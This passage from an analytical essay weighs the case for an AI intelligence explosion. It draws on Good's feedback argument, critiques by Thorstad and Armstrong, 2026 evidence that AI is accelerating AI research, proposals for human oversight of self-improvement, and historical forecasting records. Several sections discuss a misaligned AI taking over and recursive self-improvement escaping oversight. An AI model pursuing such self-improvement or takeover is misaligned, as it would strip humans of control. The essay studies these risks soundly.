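The remaining inputs are guesses. All the historical estimates come from research by humans, and nobody has observed *r* when AIs do all the research. Nobody has measured how much a fixed stock of chips would hold the AIs back, either. Finally, *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because software efficiency must have a limit, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

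### Thorstad's case against an explosion

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave Carlsmith's argument the lowest total, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that advocates have not given enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He offers several reasons to expect growth to slow down. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many parts can stall on whichever part is hardest to improve. Physics limits hardware improvement, and in several fields computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved only linearly.

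Thorstad's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is the computer chip. Doubling the number of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of effort, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, which gives an *r* of roughly 5, far above the threshold. Ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion, provided that researchers become more productive even faster. The comparison is rough because chipmakers also bought increasingly expensive equipment, which an AI couldn't replace by thinking. The chip industry therefore illustrates his point about bottlenecks better than his point about ideas.

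The evidence that performance improves only steadily depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have gained rating points at a fairly even pace as computers became exponentially faster. But each fixed gain in points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so progress that looks steady in rating points looks exponential in odds. We have no agreed unit of intelligence to settle which description is right. For the feedback loop, the relevant measure is how much research the AI can do.

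Thorstad's best-supported claim is that advocates haven't met the burden of proof. Good had no basis for writing "unquestionably", and people who treat a fast takeoff as nearly certain need evidence for all three of the missing claims. Someone who gives it a 20% chance and wants precautions needs much less evidence. The historical estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so they give little reason for confidence either way.

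### Unforeseen friction

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, argues more generally that predictions from simple models usually run into unforeseen difficulties, so people should expect delays even when they can't say what will cause them. For example, in 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin declared that "the bomber will always get through", and most military experts agreed. Engineers then developed radar and better fighter planes, and cities withstood bombing better than expected. Armstrong doubts that many people could have predicted radar, but he thinks they should have predicted that something would weaken the bomber.

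He argues that a feedback loop is especially vulnerable to surprises, because a random change is more likely to break it than to strengthen it. The nuclear chain reaction was an exception because physicists had a well-tested theory that gave them good reason not to expect surprises. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would improve itself.

If friction from unexpected problems reduced *r* by a fifth, an *r* of 1.2 would become 0.96, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. An *r* of 3 would become 2.4, and the explosion would continue. The argument from friction is therefore strong against someone who thinks *r* is barely above 1, but weak against someone with good evidence that it is much higher.

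One reader replied that surprises can also be helpful, since intelligent agents look for good ones and exploit them. Someone who had watched life evolve for a billion years, and then saw the first humans, should have expected surprises, but not only disappointing ones. Armstrong accepted the point but answered that most surprises would still be obstacles. He added that good surprises matter less in the fastest scenarios, because people would die whether an AI took over in five minutes or an hour.

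Another reader suspected that Armstrong's argument relied on hindsight. Someone using the same reasoning after the invention of the intercontinental missile would have predicted that engineers would soon find a reliable defence, and they didn't. Armstrong had pointed out that Baldwin's prediction came true once missiles replaced bombers. His examples therefore support a later and messier takeoff better than they support no takeoff, and he said he wasn't claiming that an explosion would never happen.

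Friction arose in Baldwin's case because many clever people were trying to stop the bombers, whereas most AI researchers are trying to make AI better. Armstrong agreed that this kind of friction is less relevant to AI, although that could change if governments or companies decided to slow development.

He concluded from the argument that some precautions, such as giving people better tools to contain AI while it is still improving, would be useless if takeoff took an hour but could work if it took years. Those precautions are more valuable if a reader expects more friction.

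### Whether the conclusion needs a fast takeoff

MIRI's *The Problem* covers Good's intelligence explosion in one sentence. Most of its case for rapid progress is about how much better than humans an AI could be. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can connect more chips to an AI, while the birth canal limits the size of a human brain. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

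These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stop at human level. We can infer less from them about how quickly AI research would speed up once AIs were doing it. A Go program can practise against itself and learn immediately who won, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. One reader of *The Problem* complained that its case for a fast takeoff skips important steps, and any of the three claims missing from Good's argument could be among them.

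One answer is that MIRI's main conclusion doesn't depend on takeoff speed. If AI eventually far surpasses humans and has the wrong goals, people could lose control whether it gets there gradually over ten years or in ten weeks. This fairly answers anyone who thinks refuting a fast takeoff would refute the whole argument. But MIRI also argues that developers will have to solve many problems on the first try, and a slow takeoff would give them more chances to practise on AIs too weak to take over.

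The answer also works better for lower estimates of risk than for higher ones. Suppose a fast takeoff is 50% likely and would make catastrophe certain. If a slow takeoff carried a 20% risk, the total would be 60%, and ruling out a fast takeoff would lower it to 20%, which is still a serious danger. But for the total to reach MIRI's 90%, the risk from a slow takeoff would have to be at least 80%. Anyone who drops the claim about speed but keeps the 90% needs a separate argument that extra time would help very little.

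### Signs of acceleration in 2026

By late 2026, researchers had begun to collect evidence on the first missing claim, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR's researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

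The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

Even a reliable doubling of research speed would not settle Good's first claim, because AI could speed up research once without causing an explosion. An explosion requires the faster research to produce AIs that speed it up again, and whether this compounding happens is the missing step. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

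The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggested instead that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but later. Developers train these models to work through problems at length. OpenAI's progress on a broad index of capabilities roughly doubled in speed when it introduced them in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled in speed only in late 2025. Each company had one speed-up and then roughly steady progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress generally accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Further data could help decide between the explanations, since a compounding loop should produce a second speed-up at Anthropic and a one-off gain should not.

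OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a more striking change in trend. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

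Someone who expected AI to accelerate AI research might hope to see this curve, but other causes could also produce it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power could have taken effect at once. The fitted lines fall by an average of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year over the whole period. If the recent gains were mostly delayed, that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than 0.156.

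*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of unseen text was small.

The loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the loss doesn't reflect. METR also found that two capability indexes show no break to match the one in the loss, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that models also differ in how well they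 use long outputs, so an index can keep rising steadily while the loss stands still or falls quickly.

Estimating *r* from the loss would therefore give a very different answer from estimating it with a capability index. Either estimate also requires knowing how much research effort produced the gains, which the loss record doesn't include.

### Whether AI can get more from the same hardware

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental taste, which is more directly relevant to the compute bottleneck. Experimental taste is skill at designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. A researcher with twice the taste gets the same result in half the computing time, so better taste has a similar effect to faster hardware.

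The researchers set eight open-ended problems in AI research and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The AI being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding AI. They compared the tested AI's results with the best human attempt at each problem.

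Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

In the earlier example with a compute bottleneck, *r* = 1.2 was too low for progress to accelerate. If the AIs' taste improved by more than about 50% each time software efficiency doubled, the same chips would yield enough extra research for progress to accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste against time and against a general index of capabilities. Comparing their results with the 50% threshold would require another conversion, from the index to software efficiency, and nobody has established that conversion for research at the largest scale.

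They put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model. The model's probability that better taste alone would cause an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes taste would improve as quickly in real AI development as on their eight problems.

Several of their other results suggest caution. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The models' speed at reaching good answers was improving much faster than their ability to find better ones. Good's argument depends on both speed and quality, because a machine that reproduces known improvements sooner will eventually need new ones.

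The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models roughly halved, and Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. The experts always had the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions.

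None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a serious limit on self-improvement than it seems, and it doesn't show that AIs are worse than people at inventing things. It may mean that 40 hours on one chip is too little for invention, or that these problems didn't require it.

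The test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model in the original test agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. An AI that ran experiments efficiently but chose unpromising projects could lose much of the benefit of that efficiency.

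### What could slow the loop from outside

The third claim missing from Good's argument, that nothing else slows the loop, depends partly on what people decide to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss record to propose it as a basis for shared safety standards. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures and wrote that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. This is the kind of friction Baldwin's bombers met, since it comes from people trying to prevent the predicted outcome.

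Such a limit might not slow the loop for long. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Companies could also keep discovering better methods without using them, then catch up quickly if the limit ended. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay would give people more time.

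Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a different kind of delay. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. Hospitals, courts and companies have to reorganise before they can make full use of a new technology, and that takes time even when a better model is available.

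This point concerns the step from rapid research to rapid effects on the world, so it could be right even if *r* is well above 1. A company might improve its AI a thousandfold in a year while most of its customers were still learning to use the previous version. The essay, which announces a new research organisation and sets out the organisation's views, doesn't estimate how long the delays would last. It also treats the prospects of recursive self-improvement as a question that still needs evidence.

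Slow institutions would both lower and raise the risk of a takeover. If businesses had been slow to install robots and automated factories, a misaligned AI would have fewer of them to use. But slow institutions would also be slow to adopt defences. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. If research sped up tenfold and governments still took five years to build a defence, that defence could face an AI that would have taken fifty years to develop at the old pace.

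## Technologies predicted before anyone knew how they would work

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion without knowing how to build the first ultraintelligent machine. People who defend such predictions often cite nuclear energy, which a chemist and a novelist foresaw decades before anyone knew how to release it.

### From radium to the chain reaction

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off enough heat every hour to melt more than its own weight of ice. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had discovered with Ernest Rutherford that radioactive atoms turn into other elements, thought that all heavy atoms probably held a similar store of energy. In 1904 he warned that anyone who learned to control its release would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. He didn't know how to control the release, since nothing chemists did to radium made it decay faster.

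H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's work for *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Adams (2013), in *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction*, quotes the passage in which a scientist works out how to release atomic energy in 1933 by "induction, intuition, and luck", a phrase that doesn't specify the mechanism. Wells's bombs, unlike real ones, keep exploding for days.

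On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, by then the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason, as Adams explains. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Because nuclei repel protons, the protons had to be accelerated to enormous speeds, which took far more energy than the experimenters got back. But Rutherford's argument also had an unspecified step, from the inefficiency of this one method to the conclusion that no method would produce power.

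Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper. It annoyed him, and he thought about it as he walked around London. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. Szilard later recalled realizing, as he crossed a street, that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it would sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would become two, then four, and after 20 steps about a million.

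A nuclear bomb depends on at least six things, and in September 1933 physicists had established only two of them.

| What a bomb requires | When someone established it |
|---|---|
| Atoms hold vast amounts of energy | About 1903 |
| Some particle can enter a nucleus easily | 1932 |
| That particle can split a heavy nucleus | December 1938 |
| The split releases more neutrons than it uses | 1939 |
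| Enough of those neutrons hit other nuclei to keep the reaction going | December 1942 |
| The reaction can run fast enough to cause a huge explosion | July 1945 |

### What Szilard had and what he lacked

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein has studied the patent in detail and finds that it doesn't describe a bomb, or really a reactor. In its main example, carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and emits a single neutron, which beryllium absorbs before emitting another pair. Nobody had observed such a pair. Even if the reactions had worked, each one would have led to only one more, so the chain couldn't have grown into an explosion. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction uses up energy instead of releasing it.

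Szilard came closer in a passage that mentions uranium and thorium as elements that might break apart and release energy, but he removed it before the patent was final. Wellerstein doubts that Szilard had anything like fission in mind. A reader of Wellerstein's account thought Szilard deserved more credit, and pointed out that Rutherford had proposed clusters of neutrons in 1920. Rutherford's proposal makes the patent look less eccentric, but it doesn't supply the missing element.

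Szilard chose beryllium because, according to the published atomic masses, its nucleus had enough energy to break apart into two smaller nuclei and a neutron. He couldn't explain why it didn't do so by itself, and he wondered whether a passing neutron might set it off. Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable.

Szilard then wanted to hire somebody to test all 92 elements, which he thought would cost about £2,000. Hardly anyone was interested. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, tried to raise the money and couldn't.

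Fission was discovered by people who weren't looking for a chain reaction. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. Szilard immediately saw that this might make a chain reaction possible. But a step was still missing. The physicist Edward Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether the splitting nuclei released extra neutrons. Experiments over the next few months showed that they did.

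Szilard correctly predicted in 1933 that an element that emits two neutrons when it absorbs one could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He had no evidence then that such an element existed, and beryllium, the element he had in mind, failed years before the Chicago reactor succeeded in December 1942. Adams writes that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, which is true of the chain reaction in general but not of beryllium.

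### What to believe in 1934

Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable in 1934 to dismiss Szilard's patent as too speculative to worry about. That seems a fair judgement of the design, but a physicist who heard about the idea could have asked three questions: whether beryllium would sustain a chain reaction, whether any element would, and whether people would ever release nuclear energy by any method. The probability that the answer is yes is at least as high for each question as for the one before it.

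Suppose this physicist thought there was a 10% chance that some element would work, including a 2% chance for beryllium, Szilard's best candidate. When beryllium failed, the chance that some other element would work was still about 8% (0.08 ÷ 0.98).

At an 8% chance of success, spending £2,000 on a search made sense if success was worth more than £25,000. At 1%, success had to be worth more than £200,000, which is still very little for a new source of energy or a weapon that could decide a war. The physicist could therefore have thought that Szilard was probably wrong and still have wanted somebody to test the elements. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the nuclei without noticing. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but few people paid attention to her.

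Unlike many people who make AI risk arguments, Szilard could say exactly what would fill in his missing step. He needed an element that emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and there were 92 to try. The claim that an AI would infect almost everyone without anybody noticing doesn't include a list of things to test. When an advocate can describe what would fill a gap and how to look for it, critics have something to check.

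A prediction is also more credible if several methods could reach the same goal. The essayist Gwern points out that the Wright brothers' machine could never fly like a bird, but a critic who concluded from this that people couldn't fly would have been wrong. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had several ways of producing the material for them. But this choice of methods came late. An earlier step required an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and uranium is the only one found in nature in useful quantities that can do so without first being turned into something else. If uranium had behaved like beryllium, which can't sustain the reaction, no method for the later steps would have produced the bomb.

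### The three standard examples

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the nuclear case in *The Precipice* (2020) to warn against relying on experts who call a technology impossible or distant. He adds two more examples. Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and less than four years later he was in charge of the first one. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, and flew two years later. Yudkowsky had used the same cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where he argues that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the scientists working on them.

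Ord thinks that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees but finds all three examples weaker than they look.

- Rutherford's prediction helped to bring about its own failure, since it provoked Szilard into looking for a method. Ord mentions this in a footnote, along with a suggestion that Rutherford was deliberately hiding the possibility of a weapon.
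- When somebody asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten per cent. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so his forecast may have been perfectly sensible.
- The only evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous. He may have improved the story, or he may have been expressing frustration after a bad day and not making a forecast.

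Some readers thought Aird had been too generous to the experts. One argued that if Rutherford's dismissal led to the discovery, that only shows how unpredictable technology is. Another said that if experts call a 10% chance remote, people who hear only the word "remote" will still be badly misled. This is a good reason to ask for numbers. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi that 10% isn't remote when it is the chance of dying. Fermi's estimate was high enough to justify precautions, so the story is better evidence for taking modest probabilities seriously than for distrusting experts.

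Aird's more important objection is about how Ord and Yudkowsky found these examples. If experts had called a technology impossible or far away on 1,000 occasions and been right 99% of the time, there would still be ten failures, enough for someone to find three or four striking ones. That person would find the same number if the experts had been right only 1% of the time and there were 990 failures. The examples are therefore almost no evidence of how often experts are right about such things.

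Drawing the cases at random would make an enormous difference. The chance that experts would be wrong about all four cases drawn from the 1,000 would be about one in 100 million if they were right 99% of the time, and 96% if they were right 1% of the time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, estimated a rough frequency from hand-picked cases. If only about 100 technologies have been as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies did. This is a lower bound because nobody has checked the other 98. The estimate also depends on what counts as important and on whether most people really were surprised. But it is much more useful than a few good stories, and it doesn't depend on how dramatically someone tells them.

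### A forecast that hasn't come true

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) expected people to be able to intervene in the weather and climate on a large scale within a few decades. He was at least as eminent as Rutherford, and he knew a good deal about the subject, since his team had made the first computer weather forecasts in 1950. He also had a method in mind, spreading a thin layer of dark material over ice so that the ice would absorb more sunlight and melt.

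Seventy years later, people can seed clouds, with modest effects, and their emissions have warmed the planet, but they still can't control the weather. One step von Neumann lacked was a way to calculate what an intervention would do weeks or months later. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny differences in the starting conditions can grow until they change the weather completely, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast it. Governments might still learn to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Von Neumann's prediction did not come true when he expected, but nobody has shown that it never will.

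Von Neumann knew more about the mechanism behind his prediction in 1955 than Szilard did in 1933. He had equations for the movement of the air, computers to solve them, and a material that people could buy. Szilard had a description of an element that might not exist. The usual advice, to trust a prediction more when its author can explain how it would happen, would have favoured von Neumann's, which was the wrong one. Two cases aren't enough to overturn that advice, but they show that it can lead people to trust a prediction that fails or dismiss one that comes true.

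According to Lawsnap's summary, *Can We Survive Technology*, the essay also predicted that nuclear power might soon make energy "essentially free". Reactors already existed, so the mechanism was known to work. The missing steps were about cost, and they turned out to matter more than the physics. Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler worked out in even more detail, hasn't arrived either.

### Moore's law

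In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue for another decade, raising the count from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades.

Moore's prediction differs from Szilard's because it came from a trend. He could see how engineers might manage the next doubling or two, but he couldn't have described the methods behind the later ones. Chipmakers eventually printed circuits with a type of laser that nobody had invented in 1965. Each doubling depended on solving new problems, which engineers kept doing for a long time.

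Multiplying a 90% chance for each of 20 doublings would have given only a 12% chance of all 20. That would have been badly misleading because the doublings shared a cause, a rich industry with many teams trying different methods. The companies also treated Moore's forecast as a schedule, which helped to make it true, whereas Rutherford's forecast had helped to make itself false. Dan Luu, an engineer who has scored the predictions of well-known futurists, recalls that the industry published official forecasts based on Moore's law and that chipmakers raced to beat them.

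Someone who extends a trend without understanding it can't tell when it will break. Luu gives the example of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who around 2000 expected computers to improve even faster than exponentially because of the shape of the curve. Chip engineers already knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in speed, and lecturers were teaching this to undergraduates. The number of transistors kept growing, but the speed of a single processor levelled off a few years later. A forecaster who said only that "computers" would keep improving hadn't specified which measure would improve.

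Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. By Luu's figures, the real increase was about 0.2 years per year in America and 0.3 worldwide, and it wasn't speeding up. Moore and Kurzweil both extrapolated from curves, but Moore's data were good and an industry was working to continue his trend.

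People who forecast AI capabilities from past progress are in a similar position to Moore. They can't name the methods that will produce gains three years from now, but researchers have found new methods many times before, and companies are spending heavily to find more. AI takeovers have never happened, so forecasts of them can't extend a past trend. Moore's law therefore supports forecasts of more capable AI much better than it supports forecasts of what such AI will do.

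### Scoring whole lists of predictions

Scoring every prediction on a complete list written in advance avoids picking cases by their outcomes. In 1967, the military strategist and futurist Herman Kahn published a list with Anthony Wiener of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before 2000.

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel of experts to judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the eight judges rated each item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

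Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the predictions. They may have meant something weaker than a forecast that 90% to 95% would come true. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that these odds allow probabilities of up to 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought each item on the main list was more likely than that. If so, they were greatly overconfident.

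The best-rated predictions included television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Hibernation had no known mechanism. Nuclear excavation was known to work, because the American government had dug an enormous crater with a nuclear bomb in 1962, but that didn't mean people would want it done.

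Vague wording makes such scores uncertain. The judges disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which almost any new exercise class would satisfy. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If four judges gave an item a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, its average would be 2 and it would count as accurate, even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened.

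About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication came true, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright asks whether Moore's law made that field easier to predict. It may have, but the predictions about computers might also have been less ambitious. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each of the 100 innovations was, so we can't tell how hard any of them was to foresee.

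### Three science fiction writers

A later project dealt with difficulty more directly. Karnofsky wanted to know how well people who think seriously about the future usually predict it, without choosing people who were famous for being right. He asked the research company Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and ignored their fiction. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Each entry below gives the numbers that were right, wrong and unclear.

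| | All predictions | Difficult predictions | Difficult, about technology, and with a definite date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23, 29, 14 | 10, 11, 7 | 5, 1, 4 |
| Clarke | 129, 148, 48 | 14, 10, 4 | 6, 5, 2 |
| Heinlein | 19, 41, 7 | 1, 16, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **Total** | **171, 218, 69** | **25, 37, 12** | **11, 7, 7** |

Excluding unclear cases, 44% of all the predictions came true. That share would be 37% if every unclear prediction counted as wrong and 52% if every one counted as right. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to read documents and passages from books, but he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

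Most of the predictions had no deadline, so the researchers usually filled in the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. This is a reasonable guess, but it makes many scores depend on a date the writer never gave. Of the 458 predictions, only 25 were difficult, technological and clearly dated, and 7 of those were unclear. The remaining 18 are the most trustworthy part of the sample, and 11 of them were right.

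Karnofsky concludes that Asimov did impressively well, Heinlein badly and Clarke somewhere in between, but admits that he has no standard for what counts as good. Without one, the share of correct predictions means little, because anybody can raise it by adding easy predictions. Heinlein, for example, got credit for predicting that nobody would invent time travel. Someone who gets 10 of 50 bold predictions right scores 20%, but adding 50 safe predictions that all come true raises the score to 60%.

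Luu evaluated people from Wikipedia's list of futurists and reached a much more negative conclusion. Several had written nothing precise enough to score. Among the others, Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Luu added from memory, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's wild predictions.

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on who does the scoring. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right, while Luu arrived at 7% by checking a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for that claim. Two other projects scored his 1999 predictions and found about as many true as false for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true for 2019. The scorers didn't all use the same predictions, but that can't fully explain the gap between 86% and 7%. The rules for judging partly correct predictions must also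 matter a great deal. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, describes an attempt to automate Arb's method with language models. That could make the samples much larger, but it wouldn't supply the missing dates.

### Boyle's wish list

In the 1660s Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve. The Royal Society's *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010) calls the items "forecasts" and credits Boyle with foreseeing organ transplants, satellite navigation and bulletproof vests.

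A strict reader might count ten of the 24 as achieved: longer life, flight, working under water, faster-growing crops, the transmutation of metals (in tiny amounts), precisely curved lenses, light and hard armour, a way of finding longitude, drugs that relieve pain or bring sleep, and varnish that smells when rubbed. Three clearly haven't happened: healing wounds from a distance, growing to gigantic size, and living like a fish through training alone. The other eleven depend on how generously the reader interprets the wording. For example, electric lighting may or may not count as "a perpetuall light". The share achieved is therefore 42% on a strict reading and 88% on a generous one.

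Some predictions seem successful only because the meaning of a word has changed. Boyle hoped to cure diseases "by transplantation", a word physicians of his time used for moving a disease out of a patient and into an animal or a plant. The Royal Society mistakenly takes this as a prediction of organ transplants.

Boyle's list also has no deadlines, so the number of items that have come true can only rise. Very few had come true by 1760, and more than ten may have by 2400. The items were also hopes, and Boyle may have thought some of them unlikely.

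Longitude is the item most relevant to missing mechanisms because, as with Szilard and beryllium, the goal was achievable but the proposed means was wrong. Boyle wanted a reliable way to find longitude at sea, and he separately hoped that sailors would be able to use pendulum clocks. Sailors did learn to find longitude with clocks, but pendulums don't keep good time on a rolling ship. The clockmaker John Harrison succeeded with a balance wheel and springs instead.

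### Fears that came to nothing

People who doubt that AI is dangerous cite past warnings about overpopulation, the "millennium bug" in computers, or coffee, and conclude that AI will turn out to be another false alarm. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replies that one false alarm can't show that another warning is false. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed and poisoned many people. To argue from past panics, someone has to show that needless fears are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander then noticed that he had once been impressed by an argument of the same form, based on the story of Rutherford and Szilard. The argument is that one expert was wrong to call something impossible, so another may be wrong about superintelligence.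 He thinks such stories can refute someone who is absolutely certain, but that few people are.

Many of the false alarms also differ from the claim about AI. One writer looked for predictions that trains or electricity would destroy humanity and found none from credible people. Victorian doctors did worry that the shaking of trains would drive passengers mad. Some members of the public thought that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the earth, but physicists had checked and were confident that it wouldn't. AI researchers have no consensus that AI is safe.

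The millennium bug is a poor example for a different reason: people acted on the warning. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting the dates in old software, and governments paid billions for the work. This is partly why little went wrong on 1 January 2000, so counting the warning as a failed prediction would penalize the forecasters for persuading people to act.

A long, fairly compiled record of false alarms would still be evidence. Suppose 50 serious and independent warnings of worldwide catastrophe had all failed to come true. If each had a 10% chance of coming true, the probability of 50 failures would be only about 0.5%, so a reader could safely conclude that such warnings usually deserve less than 10%. If each had a 1% chance, the probability of 50 failures would be about 61%, so the record would hardly count against a 1% estimate.

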